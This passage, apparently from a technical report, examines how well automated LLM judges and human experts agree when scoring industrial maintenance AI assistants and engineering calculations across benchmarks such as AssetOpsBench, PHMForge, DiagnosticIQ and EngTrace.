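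The same ten cases also show that the test was easy. Four of the notes concern sensors or cables, and three concern bearings. Under the judge's written rules, always answering "probably a sensor fault, possibly a bearing fault" would have been at least partly correct in seven of the ten cases, without using any data. The agent did hardly better, with eight, although its bearing alarms in two of these cases came eight days before the analyst's note, and a fixed answer cannot give early warning.

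All 130 runs led up to a real note, so they can't be used to measure how often the agent would raise an alarm about a healthy machine. To measure this, the researchers ran it 20 times on recordings from the weeks after a replacement. It stopped early twice, once with a false alarm and once to report that no alarm was needed. Each run covered only 16 to 18 days, so at a rate of one false alarm in 20 runs, a paper machine with 126 healthy components would produce about six false alarms every two and a half weeks. Twenty runs are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and it could be well below 1% or as high as 25%.

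The judge made a more basic mistake in one of these 20 runs. The agent diagnosed a sensor problem from recordings made after the mill had replaced the sensor, so the diagnosis was probably wrong. The judge marked it correct because the note was also about a sensor.

### When an early alarm counts as correct

To score alarms against notes, an evaluator has to decide how far apart in time an alarm and a note can be and still match. In a constructed example, a bearing fault first shows in the signal on 10 May, and an analyst writes a note on 16 May. The table shows how four alarms, each from a different detector, would score under three possible time windows.

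| Alarm | State of the machine | Up to 3 days before the note | Up to 10 days before the note | Up to 10 days before or after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 May | No fault yet; a loose cable set off the alarm | False | Correct | Correct |
| 11 May | Fault has shown for one day | False | Correct | Correct |
| 15 May | Fault has shown for five days | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 20 May | Analyst has already reported the fault | False | False | Correct |

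The most useful alarm is the one on 11 May, which gives the mill five days' more warning than the analyst's note. Under the three-day window, it counts as a false alarm and the fault counts as missed. If every fault followed this pattern, a detector that always raised its alarm a day after the first sign would score zero and one that waited until the day before the note would get full marks, so a team choosing between them by this score would pick the slower one.

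A wider window fixes this but also counts more chance alarms as detections. Suppose a detector raises an alarm at random on 10% of days. It would be credited with catching 34% of the noted faults with the three-day window, 69% with the ten-day window, and 89% with ten days on either side. An evaluation with a wide window therefore also needs to report how often the detector raises alarms when there is no fault.

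If the evaluator knows that the fault first appeared on 10 May, they don't need to guess at a window. An alarm between 10 and 16 May is correct, and the score can include how much earlier it came than the analyst's note. Without that date, the next best option is to base the window on the note's wording, as Löwenmark and colleagues propose. After "BPFO low levels, keep watch", the fault is still present, so recordings from before and after the note should show it. After "Sensor replaced OK", only recordings from before the note should show the fault.

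No single window suits all faults. The bearing in the drying cylinder had shown signs for four months before the first of its three notes, so an alarm 50 days before that note would have been right. An alarm that early would probably be wrong for a cable that somebody damaged the day before the note. For the 21,090 pairs from the two mills, the 2021 study gives a window of ten days on either side of the note, but the catalogue entry gives only the ten days before it.

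### What to add to the notes

A note is good evidence that an analyst saw something worth reporting on a certain component by a certain date. That is enough to test whether a detector flags the faults that analysts flag, and often whether it names the right type. A note is poor evidence of when the fault began, and it doesn't prove that the diagnosis was right. A few extra fields would help:

| Extra field | Problem it would fix |
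|---|---|
| Date on which the fault first shows in the recordings | Early alarms count as false, and lucky ones as correct |
| Sensor in which the fault shows | Clean recordings from other sensors get the label "faulty" |
| Analyst's confidence | "Sensor broken ??" counts as much as a firm diagnosis |
| Reason for the work, either a fault or routine replacement | Detectors lose marks for finding no fault before routine work |
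| Date of the repair and what the mechanic found | A wrong diagnosis becomes the right answer, and recordings made after a repair count as faulty |

The first date takes the most work, because an analyst has to go back through old recordings to find it. It also depends on judgement, since someone who knows that a bearing failed may see signs in early recordings that nobody could have recognised at the time. It would therefore be sensible to have two analysts date a sample of faults separately. They would have to do it soon, because the mills' database held 2,385 notes from five years but recordings for only the 319 notes from the last six months. The mechanic's findings are the strongest check on a diagnosis, but they exist only for components that somebody opened.

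Adding fields to the notes cannot help with faults that nobody wrote down. Analysts mostly look where the existing system raises an alarm, so their notes mostly cover faults it can already detect. If a new detector finds a fault that the old system missed, its alarm has no matching note and counts as false. For this reason, Löwenmark and colleagues left recordings without notes out of their tests. They expect that checking these recordings would take analysts considerable effort.

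A mill could limit that effort by having analysts examine a random sample of components without notes, including some that the new detector flagged and some that it didn't. The analysts would write "nothing found" when they found no fault. Suppose the detector flags 50 components without notes, and analysts find real faults in 15 of them. Scoring the detector against the notes alone would count all 50 alarms as false, when only 35 are. Examining the components that the detector didn't flag would show how many faults both it and the old system had missed.

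## Whether plant experts and automated judges agree about maintenance assistants

In the paper-mill study, an analyst helped check only ten of the automated judge's verdicts. Larger comparisons between experts and automated judges come from benchmarks for *maintenance assistants*, AI agents that answer questions about industrial equipment. These agents are language models that can call software tools. If an engineer asks why a chiller is losing efficiency, the agent might fetch temperature readings, look up the ways chillers fail, search past work orders and then write a diagnosis. A benchmark is a fixed set of such questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers.

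*AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark built at IBM from the records of data-centre cooling equipment. The benchmark includes 2.3 million sensor readings from four chillers and two air-handling units, about 4,200 work orders spanning 11 years, and 53 records of how such equipment fails. The team spent 18 months writing the benchmark's 141 questions with reliability engineers.

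Experts can contribute to a benchmark by rating the questions or the assistants' answers. Published agreement figures are easy to misread because some cover the questions and others the answers.

### Checking a judge's verdicts on answers

One AssetOpsBench question is how much energy Chiller 9 will use in the week of 27 April 2020. The chiller's power reading was zero from 20 to 25 April because the machine was not running, so the agent should respond that the data do not allow a forecast. A second question is worded almost the same way but calls for a forecast based on data from the week of 27 April, and the agent should produce one.

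The automated judge receives the engineers' knowledge through a written description of the expected answer. These descriptions can contain mistakes. For example, the description for the second question requires the agent to have recovered from "initial analysis errors". Read literally, this would penalise an agent that made no errors.

The judge is Llama 4 Maverick, a model Meta released in April 2025. It receives the question, the expected answer, and the agent's reasoning and final response. It then decides whether the agent completed the task, used the right data and reached the right result.

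To check the judge, Patel and colleagues asked four domain experts to assess answers to 40 tasks, using six yes-or-no questions for each. Llama 4 Maverick agreed with the experts on 75% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.55. GPT-4.1 agreed on 69%, with a kappa of 0.44, so the team chose Llama. The 75% and the 0.55 cannot both come from a single table of yes-or-no verdicts, because the highest kappa possible with 75% agreement is about 0.53. The team may have calculated kappa for each of the six questions and averaged the results.

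The experts worked through four forms of ten tasks each, and the team counts 240 data points. Since 4 × 10 × 6 = 240, only one expert seems to have judged each answer. If so, nobody knows how often a second expert would have agreed with the first. An automated judge that matches one expert 75% of the time might be poor, or about as good as another expert.

The experts also had only the information that the judge had. This makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out much of what an engineer could contribute. For example, if an agent reads the wrong sensor and reports a plausible temperature, neither the judge nor the expert could detect the error unless the expected answer includes the right value. An engineer at the plant would check the sensor history and could find the error there.

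Llama 4 Maverick also judged its own answers. On 99 of the questions, it marked 52% of tasks as completed for GPT-4.1 and 46% for itself. A judge that disagrees with experts on a quarter of verdicts could create or hide a six-point gap if its errors favoured one model's writing style. A team can test for this by measuring the judge's agreement with experts separately for each model's answers.

### What an average over many raters hides

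Patel and colleagues also asked domain experts, including reliability engineers, maintenance engineers and data scientists, to rate how realistic 25 questions were on a scale from 1 (not realistic) to 3 (highly realistic). The intraclass correlation was 0.23 for a single participant's ratings and 0.88 for the panel's average ratings. Fleiss' kappa, a relative of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.21.

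The two ICCs differ so much because averaging cancels out individual differences. The *Spearman–Brown formula* predicts by how much. If R₁ is the reliability of one rating, the reliability of an average of k ratings is:

Rₖ = k × R₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × R₁)

With the panel's single-rater ICC of 0.233, the formula gives these values:

| Ratings averaged for each question | Reliability of the average |
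|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.75 |
| 25 | 0.88 |

Solving the formula for k shows how many ratings the published figures imply:

k = Rₖ × (1 − R₁) / (R₁ × (1 − Rₖ)) = (0.882 × 0.767) / (0.233 × 0.118) ≈ 24.6

Patel and colleagues apparently averaged about 25 ratings per question. The panel probably had about 25 people, but they do not state how many took part.

There were also 25 questions, so the ICC may have been calculated from a table that was reversed by mistake. The table should have a row for each rated item and a column for each rater. If these are swapped, the software treats the questions as raters and the participants as the items being rated. The result then shows how reliably the ratings separate generous participants from strict ones. Suppose one participant gives every question a 3, another gives every question a 2, and a third gives every question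 a 1. The reversed table yields a perfect ICC of 1, although these ratings do not distinguish between the questions. The published figures fit either explanation, and only the panel size or the raw ratings would show which is right.

Even with the table the right way round, an average doesn't show who disagreed or what they disagreed about. In a constructed example, 12 maintenance engineers and 12 data scientists rate two questions. Everyone gives the first question a 2. The engineers give the second a 1 because no technician would ask it, and the data scientists give it a 3. Both questions average 2, but the second one needs rewriting.

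A plant that has one engineer review each answer also gets no benefit from averaging. If that engineer's ratings are as noisy as a single panel member's, their reliability is 0.233. Even a perfect judge can then be expected to correlate with them at no more than the square root of that reliability, √0.233 ≈ 0.48. Low agreement with a single expert is therefore weak evidence against a judge, unless someone has also measured how well experts agree with each other.

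### Comparing experts and a judge on the same scale

Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) made both measurements in *PHMForge*. Their benchmark has 99 tasks about jet engines, bearings, motors, gearboxes, batteries and other equipment. An agent might have to estimate how long an engine will last, classify a bearing fault or weigh the cost of early maintenance. The team that wrote the tasks included asset specialists, a data scientist and a maintenance technician.

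For a sample of 30 tasks, two specialists each gave three ratings on a four-point scale without seeing the other's scores. They rated whether the task sounded like a real request, whether its difficulty was suitable, and whether its stored answer was correct. Claude Sonnet 4.0, which Anthropic released in May 2025, then rated the same tasks by the same rubric. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was as follows:

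| Rating | Between two experts (95% interval) | Between the judge and the experts' consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | 0.78 (0.71–0.85) | 0.55 |
| Difficulty | 0.74 (0.66–0.81) | 0.58 |
| Correctness of the stored answer | 0.82 (0.75–0.88) | 0.71 |
| All three | 0.78 (0.73–0.83) | 0.61 |

The gap between the judge and the experts is larger than the alphas of 0.61 and 0.78 suggest. A consensus of two experts contains less individual error than either expert's rating, so a third expert of the same quality should agree with the consensus better than the two experts agree with each other. If the consensus is roughly an average and the experts' errors are independent, the third expert's alpha would be about 0.83, well above the judge's 0.61.

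The judge did best on correctness, where a rater can compare the stored answer with the source it cites. With only 30 tasks, part of the difference between 0.82 and 0.71 could be chance. The gap on realism is twice as large. Realism depends on how technicians and plant managers talk, which may be harder to learn from published text. Claude consistently rated realism too high and how suitable the difficulty was too low. A team could correct a constant error like this without changing the model. Databricks and Amazon have used more elaborate methods to fit judges to expert ratings.

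Li and colleagues concluded that expert consensus should remain the authority for their benchmark and that automated judges are unreliable for assessing difficulty. Their evidence concerns the quality of test questions. They did not use Claude to score assistants' answers, which PHMForge mostly checks against stored values. A judge that cannot tell whether a question is realistic might still recognise a wrong diagnosis, particularly if it is given the correct one.

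The experts' high agreement should also be treated with some caution. Two specialists in PHMForge agreed on realism with an alpha of 0.78, while AssetOpsBench reports an ICC of 0.23 for single ratings of the same quality. The PHMForge specialists belonged to the small group that had written the tasks, so they probably shared a view of what makes a good task. They also had a four-point scale and a written description of realism. In AssetOpsBench, 18 months of work with engineers may have already removed the unrealistic questions. Most of the remaining variation would then come from personal taste, and the ICC would be low even with careful raters.

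Disagreement between the two specialists helped Li and colleagues find tasks that needed changes. On seven of the 30 tasks, the specialists differed by at least two points on one of the ratings, which a single average score would have hidden. Each reread the task knowing the other's score, and if they still disagreed, they discussed it with a third member of the group. The team revised six of these tasks, for example by rewording a request or tightening the margin of error for an answer, and replaced the seventh.

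### When practitioners fail the test

In *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave maintenance questions to people with relevant experience, and many of the AI models did better than they did.

Their benchmark begins with 118 alarm rules for building equipment. Each rule pairs sensor conditions with a list of causes or repairs for a technician to check. One rule applies when a chiller reports that it is off but has drawn more than 5 kilowatts for three hours, and one possible cause it lists is the oil heater. Software turned the rules into 6,690 multiple-choice questions. In the most common type, the correct option comes from the rule's own list and the wrong options come from other rules.

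Nine people each answered 40 of these questions without outside help. They averaged 45.0%, compared with 25% for guessing. The best respondent scored 67.5% (95% interval about 52% to 80%). Seven of the 29 models scored higher on the same questions, with a top score of 80%, but none was significantly better.

The respondents were engineering practitioners from the researchers' network. Six reported some experience in reliability and engineering, and three reported basic familiarity. None had certificates in fault detection. By contrast, the ten experts who developed the rules had 10 to 15 years of experience each, and the team as a whole held certificates in energy management, maintenance and related fields. So the test compares AI models with people who work around the equipment, and does not show that models outperform specialists in diagnosing its faults.

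Still, the respondents are similar to the people a company might ask to review an assistant's answers. Their stated experience would have been a poor guide for choosing among them. The top scorer claimed only basic familiarity. The four respondents who said they had worked with chillers, some of whom also listed air-handling units, averaged 41.9%.

On 12 questions, all nine respondents chose a wrong option. Random guessing would produce about three such questions (0.75⁹ × 40 ≈ 3), so it doesn't explain the result. The respondents must have shared some wrong ideas or had sensible reasons for preferring options that the answer key counts as wrong. The rule authors had labelled all 12 questions as entry-level, and the leading model answered ten of them correctly.

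The answer key may be wrong for some questions. Each rule lists things worth checking, but the questions are not based on actual breakdowns, so nobody can inspect a machine to see which option was right. An option borrowed from another rule might also be a reasonable explanation. The experts reviewed the generated prompts for layout and flow, which does not establish that every option marked wrong is wrong. One sample question offers "Belts are loose or broken" and "Broken Belt" as separate options.

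In another example, a pump is running, but the pressure is more than 4 psi away from its target and the output of the motor's speed control equals its daily average. A model attributed this to faulty pressure sensors and wrote a fluent explanation. An expert rated the explanation 2 out of 10 and pointed out that the motor should have been changing speed but was not, which could mean that the control was in manual mode or that the control system had failed. That diagnosis was not among the four options, so neither an expert nor a model could have scored a point for it.

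Specialist reviewers did not agree closely with each other either. Five domain experts rated a model's explanations for 27 questions, and their pairwise kappa was 0.22 to 0.28, weighted to count large differences more heavily. De Silva and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to one expert whose ratings differed from the others'. They also note that the experts expected different levels of detail, which a rubric could have settled in advance.

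### Whether experts are the ground truth

*Ground truth* is the answer that an evaluation measures everything else against. The case for using experts' judgements as ground truth is that experts know things that are not in the text an automated judge reads. The pump expert knew how a motor speed should behave and could propose a cause that nobody had listed. Experts can also reject the question, as the PHMForge specialists did when they replaced a task.

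The argument against using experts' judgements as ground truth is that experts disagree and can be wrong together. DiagnosticIQ's nine respondents failed the same 12 questions, and a majority vote would have made their answers look more certain. A company that used that vote as ground truth would have marked a model down each time it gave the rule authors' answer to one of those questions.

But DiagnosticIQ's answer key is also expert judgement. It deserves more trust than the respondents' votes mainly because the experts who wrote it had more relevant experience and more chances to discover their mistakes. They refined the rules over seven years of use and monitored the energy savings for six months after technicians acted on an alarm. The survey votes were not tested this way. Savings are evidence that acting on a rule was worthwhile, but not that each cause it lists is the most likely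 one.

Much of the dispute goes away once an evaluation states exactly what it wants to know. Different questions have different authorities:

| Question about an assistant | What to compare it with |
|---|---|
| Did it diagnose the fault correctly? | What a mechanic found, or separate diagnoses by specialists in that machine |
| Did it predict correctly how long the part would last? | Data from parts that ran until they failed |
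| Did it apply a safety standard correctly? | The standard, as two specialists read it separately |
| Does the test question resemble a real request? | Ratings by several of the people who make such requests |
| Can a technician follow its instructions? | Technicians who try to follow them |

Although the DiagnosticIQ respondents would be poor judges of the diagnosis, they would be good judges of the instructions, because people like them would have to carry out the repair. Their low scores make it more important that they review the instructions, since a technician who cannot recognise a wrong diagnosis needs an assistant that explains what to check first.

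PHMForge divides its questions in a similar way. Li and colleagues take the correct answers for remaining life and fault type from existing data where they can. For questions of cost or safety, one specialist derives the answer from published standards and literature, and a second specialist derives it again. The team keeps the question only if the two answers match. This makes the answer key more reliable, but it also removes questions on which competent people disagree, which a plant will still face. An assistant's score on the remaining questions may therefore be higher than its success rate on difficult decisions in a plant.

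A company can apply the same principle to its reviewers by giving them a few cases with known outcomes. An engineer who can diagnose past chiller faults from the sensor records, without seeing the repair reports, has shown the skill the review requires. A job title or self-reported experience is weaker evidence, as the nine respondents showed.

### Numbers that a judge cannot check from the text

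Some answers contain a value that looks plausible whether it is right or wrong. In *IM-Chat*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) developed an assistant for injection moulding, in which a machine melts plastic and forces it into a mould. The best machine settings depend on the plastic, the machine, and the temperature and humidity of the room. Experienced operators adjust them by trial and judgement, and many are retiring.

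IM-Chat can search the internet, a table of common defects and a set of manuals. It can also call a separate model, trained on data from real machines, that recommends numerical settings for the current conditions. Domain experts used a ten-point rubric to score the relevance and correctness of its answers to 100 tasks that needed one of these tools and 60 that needed several. GPT-4o then scored answers using instructions adapted to the trade. More capable language models tended to do better, especially on the tasks that combined tools. GPT-4o was also one of the three models tested, which raises the same concern as Llama 4 Maverick scoring its own answers.

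Experts and automated judges probably disagree most about numerical settings. In a constructed example, the settings model recommends a melt temperature of 215°C, but the assistant writes 251°C. Many plastics are moulded at around 250°C, so the figure looks plausible. A judge that sees only the question and the answer can confirm that the answer recommends a temperature, gives a unit and mentions the humidity. An operator who knows that this plastic starts to degrade at 240°C would reject the answer at once.

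If one score covers relevance and correctness together, even a judge that notices the error might take off only a few points, because the rest of the answer is relevant and well explained. But the wrong temperature makes the whole answer useless. A rubric can prevent such a lenient score by making a wrong setting an automatic fail.

However good its prompt, a judge cannot check an answer against a value it never receives. Ordinary software could compare the number in the answer with the number from the settings model, and would catch 251 in place of 215 every time. But the settings model itself could be wrong. An experienced operator can reject an unreasonable value, but may not be able to tell whether 215°C or 219°C is better on a humid day. Finding out requires moulding some parts and measuring them.

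### Why judges can agree and still be wrong

Rerunning an automated judge or comparing it with a second judge saves expensive expert time, but does not establish that its verdicts are *valid*, or correct. Patel and colleagues ran their judge five times, and its verdicts agreed across runs about 97% of the time, which shows that it is *consistent*. However, the same judge had agreed with experts on only 75% of verdicts.

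A study of AI-generated wind-turbine reports relied on comparing two judges, whose scores had a correlation of 0.91 on 20 images. Even with so few images, the 95% interval runs from about 0.78 to 0.96, so the judges probably ranked the reports in much the same order. A turbine inspector might rank them differently. One judge could also have scored every report higher than the other by a fixed amount without changing the correlation.

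High agreement between two judges does not show that either is accurate. Suppose both grade the same set of answers as pass or fail, and they agree on 97% of them. On the other 3%, one judge is right and the other is wrong. On the 97%, they are either both right or both wrong, and we can't tell which from their agreement alone. Their average accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 1.5% to 98.5%.

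The extremes are unlikely, but two judges may well share mistakes because they may have learned from similar text and usually receive the same instructions and reference answer. The judge in the paper-mill study could not determine from the notes that two roller replacements were routine, and a second judge with the same notes would probably have made the same mistake. Averaging the two would not have helped, since the gain that the Spearman–Brown formula predicts depends on raters making different errors.

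Comparing automated judges can help a team decide which answers an expert should review. The team can send the expert the answers on which two judges disagree, as Los Alamos did with photographs that several detectors flagged. It also needs to send a random sample of the answers on which they agree, because otherwise it will miss the mistakes that both judges make.

### Whether newer judges have closed the gap

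The judges in these comparisons are old for the field. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.0 from the spring of 2025. Li and colleagues tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, as an agent on tasks, but did not compare it with the experts as a judge. These benchmarks therefore don't show whether the gap has narrowed.

DiagnosticIQ provides indirect evidence that a newer judge would at least know more about maintenance. Averaged over equipment types, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 62.5% and the newer Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.6%. But newer models did not always score higher. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 64.8%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is about a year older, scored 70.6%.

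Another test by De Silva and colleagues relates more directly to judging. They reversed the comparisons in the sensor conditions, so that "above 80°F" became "below 80°F", and added "None of the above" as an option. Claude Opus 4.6 still picked the originally correct answer on 63% of the questions and picked "None of the above" on only 21%. Some of the original answers may still be defensible, since a faulty sensor can read too high or too low. But a judge with this tendency could approve a diagnosis because it is the usual one for that type of alarm, even when the readings contradict it.

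A team could repeat the PHMForge comparison with a current model without new expert time, because the specialists have already rated the 30 tasks. The team could also test a judge of maintenance answers by adding pairs of cases that give the same diagnosis, where the readings support the diagnosis in one case and rule it out in the other. An expert would have to confirm each pair only once, and the team could reuse the pairs to test every later judge.

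## How engineers marked AI solutions step by step in EngTrace

Most experts in the maintenance studies rated a question or an answer as a whole. In *EngTrace*, Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025) asked engineers to mark each intermediate result in AI models' engineering calculations, and used these marks to rebuild an automated evaluator. Their benchmark covers chemical, electrical, civil, industrial and mechanical engineering.

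### Right numbers, wrong reasoning

To calculate how much water an open channel carries, an engineer needs its hydraulic radius (R), which is the cross-sectional area of the water (A) divided by the length of bed and wall that the water touches (P). One solution in EngTrace gives the formula upside down, as R = P / A, but then correctly divides A by P (6.48 / 7.5 = 0.864 m) and gets the correct flow. Gull and colleagues planted this error to test their evaluator. Checking only the final answer would miss it, but an engineer who reused the formula for another channel would get the wrong flow.

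Correct work can also fail an automated check, as with ABB's control diagrams. The reference answer to one signal-processing question is cos(15πn/8), and a model answered cos(πn/8). The two are equal for whole numbers n because 15π/8 is π/8 short of a full turn. Two experts marked the answer correct, but the software compared the numbers in the formulas and gave it only partial credit.

### How the evaluator works

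EngTrace generates its problems from 150 templates, which are short programs that engineers wrote and certified. One template generates problems about calculating the peak runoff from a piece of land during a storm. Each time it runs, it draws new values for the rainfall, area and land use, and produces a question with a worked solution. If the land has two uses, the solution needs an extra step to average their runoff coefficients. Because the template calculates the solution, the evaluator has the correct value of every intermediate quantity, which Gull and colleagues call a *milestone*.

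The evaluator checks the final answer, the milestones and the arithmetic. The table shows how it scored an attempt by the model Qwen3-235B to estimate the viscosity of a gas:

| Check | What the evaluator found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | The model gave 6.762 × 10⁻⁵ Pa·s; the correct value is 2.139 × 10⁻⁵ | Incorrect |
| Milestones | Software found one of the seven values, in different units. An automated judge ruled on the rest: two reached, two missing, two not needed | 3 of 7, or 0.43 |
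| Arithmetic | The numbers in one printed division give 6.763 × 10¹³, but the model wrote 6.762 × 10⁻⁵ | One of nine steps flagged |

The milestone score gives credit for partly correct work, but it also depends on whether a model follows the same steps as the reference solution. Another question asks for the vorticity of a fluid, a measure of its local rotation, at a given point. The reference solution evaluates two derivatives at that point and subtracts one from the other. One model subtracted the derivatives algebraically first to get 3x, then substituted x = 1.3 to get 3.9. The method is valid and the answer is correct, but the solution scores only a third because it skips two of the three milestones.

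Counting unnecessary milestones affects comparisons between models. Claude Sonnet 5's average milestone score was 0.922, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's was 0.899. When Gull and colleagues left out the milestones that the judge had ruled unnecessary, the scores were 0.984 and 0.982. Most of the gap therefore came from how much of the working each model wrote down.

### The expert study

For an earlier version of EngTrace, experts scored 100 solutions on a scale from 1 to 5. That version's evaluator compared a solution's steps with the reference steps, and a panel of language models assessed the steps that didn't match. The evaluator's scores had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the experts' scores, but the experts' scores could not show which steps the evaluator had misjudged.

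The later study collected much more detail:

1. Fifteen experts, three from each branch of engineering, received AI solutions to 60 problems, 300 solutions in all. They did not know which model had written which solution.
2. They labelled every step, milestone and final answer. Whenever they labelled a step incorrect, they wrote down why, which produced 1,042 reasons.
3. They labelled some of the solutions again without seeing their first labels.
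4. They adjudicated the 255 steps on which they had split, settling on one label for each.

Agreement was lower for the more detailed judgements:

| Labels compared | Agreement (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|
| Different experts, final answers | 0.966 |
| Different experts, milestones | 0.880 |
| Different experts, steps | 0.781 |
| The same expert, first and second time | 0.828 |

To mark a final answer, an expert mostly compares it with a known value. A milestone takes more judgement, because a solution may have reached a value without stating it. For a step, the expert has to consider the rule, the numbers and the assumptions behind them. It may also be unclear whether to mark a step wrong when it correctly uses an earlier wrong value. Experts who relabelled solutions agreed with their own earlier labels at only 0.828, so many of the disagreements were probably over cases that one person might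 decide either way.

Judgements of a whole argument can be much more consistent. In *Beyond Output Correctness* (2026), three experts judged whether a model's reasoning about a piece of code was correct overall, with a kappa of 0.91 on one set of problems and 0.95 on another. About 4% of cases needed adjudication. In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026), a study of multi-step reasoning, two annotators also labelled individual steps, and a single disputed step was enough to send the whole response to adjudication. This happened to 31.7% of responses. If two annotators agree on 97% of steps, for example, about a quarter of ten-step solutions will contain a dispute (1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.26).

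Agreement also depends on who does the labelling. For the earlier version of EngTrace, three annotators sorted 2,200 failed solutions from all branches by the most basic error in each, with a kappa of 0.52. They mostly disagreed about whether the error began in the arithmetic or in an earlier choice of assumption or formula. In a later round, three experts from the relevant branch read each of 137 wrong answers, working through the same questions in the same order, and their kappa was 0.91. The two rounds used different solutions, but matching experts to their own field may well have helped.

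### From a disputed step to a rule

In a constructed example, a solution to the channel problem contains the step "R = 6.48 / 7.5 = 0.87 m". The next step uses the unrounded value, 0.864, so the final flow is correct. Three experts label the step:

| Expert | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A | Incorrect | 0.864 rounds to 0.86 |
| B | Correct | The later steps use 0.864, so the flow is right |
| C | Incorrect | The printed result doesn't follow from the printed numbers |

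A majority vote would settle the label, but B would probably accept the next step of this kind. When the experts compare their reasons, they find that they agree about the arithmetic and differ only on whether a harmless slip makes a step incorrect. They decide that the label should describe the step itself, whatever happens later, and mark this step incorrect.

Software can apply that decision by repeating the calculation with the printed numbers, rounding the result to as many digits as the solution shows, and flagging the step if the result differs from the solution's. Here it gets 0.86 instead of 0.87, so it flags the step.

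EngTrace's arithmetic check works in much the same way. A fixed 1% tolerance would be simpler, but it would miss the error in 0.87, which is only 0.7% too high, and would flag "2 / 3 = 0.7", which is 5% off but correctly rounded. Gull and colleagues compared both methods with the experts' labels on solutions whose final answers were right. With the rule based on printed digits, 82% of flags were correct and the check found 43% of the wrong steps. With the 1% tolerance, the figures were 17% and 4%.

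When experts disagree, another person can adjudicate or join their discussion. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* used a separate annotator for every disputed response. In *EngiAgent* (2026), which covers open-ended engineering problems, two annotators discussed their disputed cases with a third, senior expert. A separate adjudicator takes less expert time, but all the hard cases then depend on one person's habits. A discussion is more likely to produce a rule that the whole group understands and applies.

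### What the labels changed

Gull and colleagues used the labels to compare six evaluator designs. The experts had found 178 wrong steps in solutions with correct final answers, and 175 of them were calculation slips. Software can detect many slips by repeating the calculation, so the new evaluator does not need an automated judge for this. It uses one mainly for milestones that the software cannot find.

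The final-answer check improved the most. The old step-matching method agreed with the experts on 74.7% of answers and the new check on 98.6%, excluding the 19 solutions whose answers the experts had marked partly correct. Gull and colleagues had used the experts' verdicts to help set the new check's tolerance, so they also fitted it on half of the solutions and tested it on the other half. Agreement was 91.5% or 93.9%, depending on which half they used for fitting. Both figures include the partly correct answers, as does the new check's 93.0% agreement over all 300 solutions, which means it matched the experts on only about two of those 19 answers.

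The old checker may have made models look considerably worse than they were. In the earlier version of EngTrace, the best of 27 models got 65% of final answers right. In the current version, nine of eleven models score above 90%. The problems and the models have also changed, so it is unclear how much of the rise is due to the change of checker.

Errors of principle are still hard to detect automatically. Gull and colleagues planted 60 of them, including the inverted hydraulic radius, and the checks that don't use a language model caught none. They also tested four automated judges on the altered steps. The best, Grok 4.6, caught 22, and Claude Opus 4.5 caught eight. None raised a false alarm on the unaltered steps, so a flag from one of them deserves attention, but a step without a flag may still be wrong. The experts found few such errors behind right answers, but EngTrace problems supply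 most of the data and often the formula too. In a plant, an engineer has to choose both, which leaves more room for a wrong assumption.

### Testing the evaluator on new solutions

Gull and colleagues also asked experts to check samples of the new evaluator's decisions on solutions from the eleven models in the main evaluation, which had played no part in its design:

| Evaluator's decision | Expert readings | Expert agreed |
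|---|---|---|
| Final answer correct | 166 | 160 |
| Final answer partly correct | 36 | 9 |
| Final answer incorrect | 86 | 75 |
| Milestone reached, according to the judge | 98 | 83 |
| Milestone missing, according to the judge | 96 | 75 |
| Arithmetic slip | 189 | 171 |

Partial credit was again the weak point. Experts called half of the "partly correct" answers fully correct and a quarter wrong. In 33 of the 75 readings where they agreed that a milestone was missing, they thought the solution hadn't needed it.

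The experts did not confirm 6 of the 166 "correct" verdicts, a small share that still matters when scores are high. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 98.8% on 2,250 problems, so it lost the equivalent of 27 answers. If experts rejected the same share of its credited answers, it would lose about 80 more. Some of these errors are tiny. The answer to one question about waiting times is 3.45 minutes, and the evaluator accepted 3.44 because it allows a difference of one in the last digit. Two experts rejected 3.44 because the unrounded value is 3.4475. Even so, a difference of a point or two between the top models is too small to rely on.

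### What it costs and when it is worth it

Gull and colleagues report the number of labels but not the hours. If three experts labelled each of the 300 solutions, at an assumed 15 minutes per solution, the work would take 225 hours, or 15 hours for each of 15 experts. If three experts spent five minutes on each of the 255 disputed steps, adjudication would add about 64 hours. Writing guidelines, training the experts and relabelling would take more time. Published times are rare, but *StemBind* (2026), a benchmark of visual reasoning, took two or three annotators and an adjudicator about a month and a half.

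A plant can justify this work for a calculation that an AI system will repeat many times and where a mistake is expensive, such as sizing safety valves. The plant can reuse the labels each time it changes its automated evaluator, as Gull and colleagues did with their six designs. A new AI model will write new solutions, but the rules from adjudication still apply to them. If the plant needs a calculation only once, having an engineer check the result is cheaper.

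Step labels also work best when there is a reference solution to compare with. Design problems often have several good solutions, and *StructureClaw* (2026), a structural engineering benchmark, warns that its reference models may not cover all the equivalent ones. A simpler label may be enough for such problems. In *EngiAgent*, two annotators judged only whether each of 53 cases was feasible, and they disagreed on four.

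For a single type of calculation, a plant could start with two engineers each marking the same 40 solutions. At 15 minutes per solution, this would take 20 hours of their combined time, before adjudication. Software should check the arithmetic first so the engineers can concentrate on formulas and assumptions. They should spend most of their time on the harder problems. When experts read the 137 wrong answers in EngTrace, they blamed a wrong formula or principle in 3% of readings on easy problems and 28% on advanced ones. The sample should also include solutions with correct final answers, since some may contain errors like the inverted hydraulic radius.

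## How Microsoft turned written critiques into a scoring rubric

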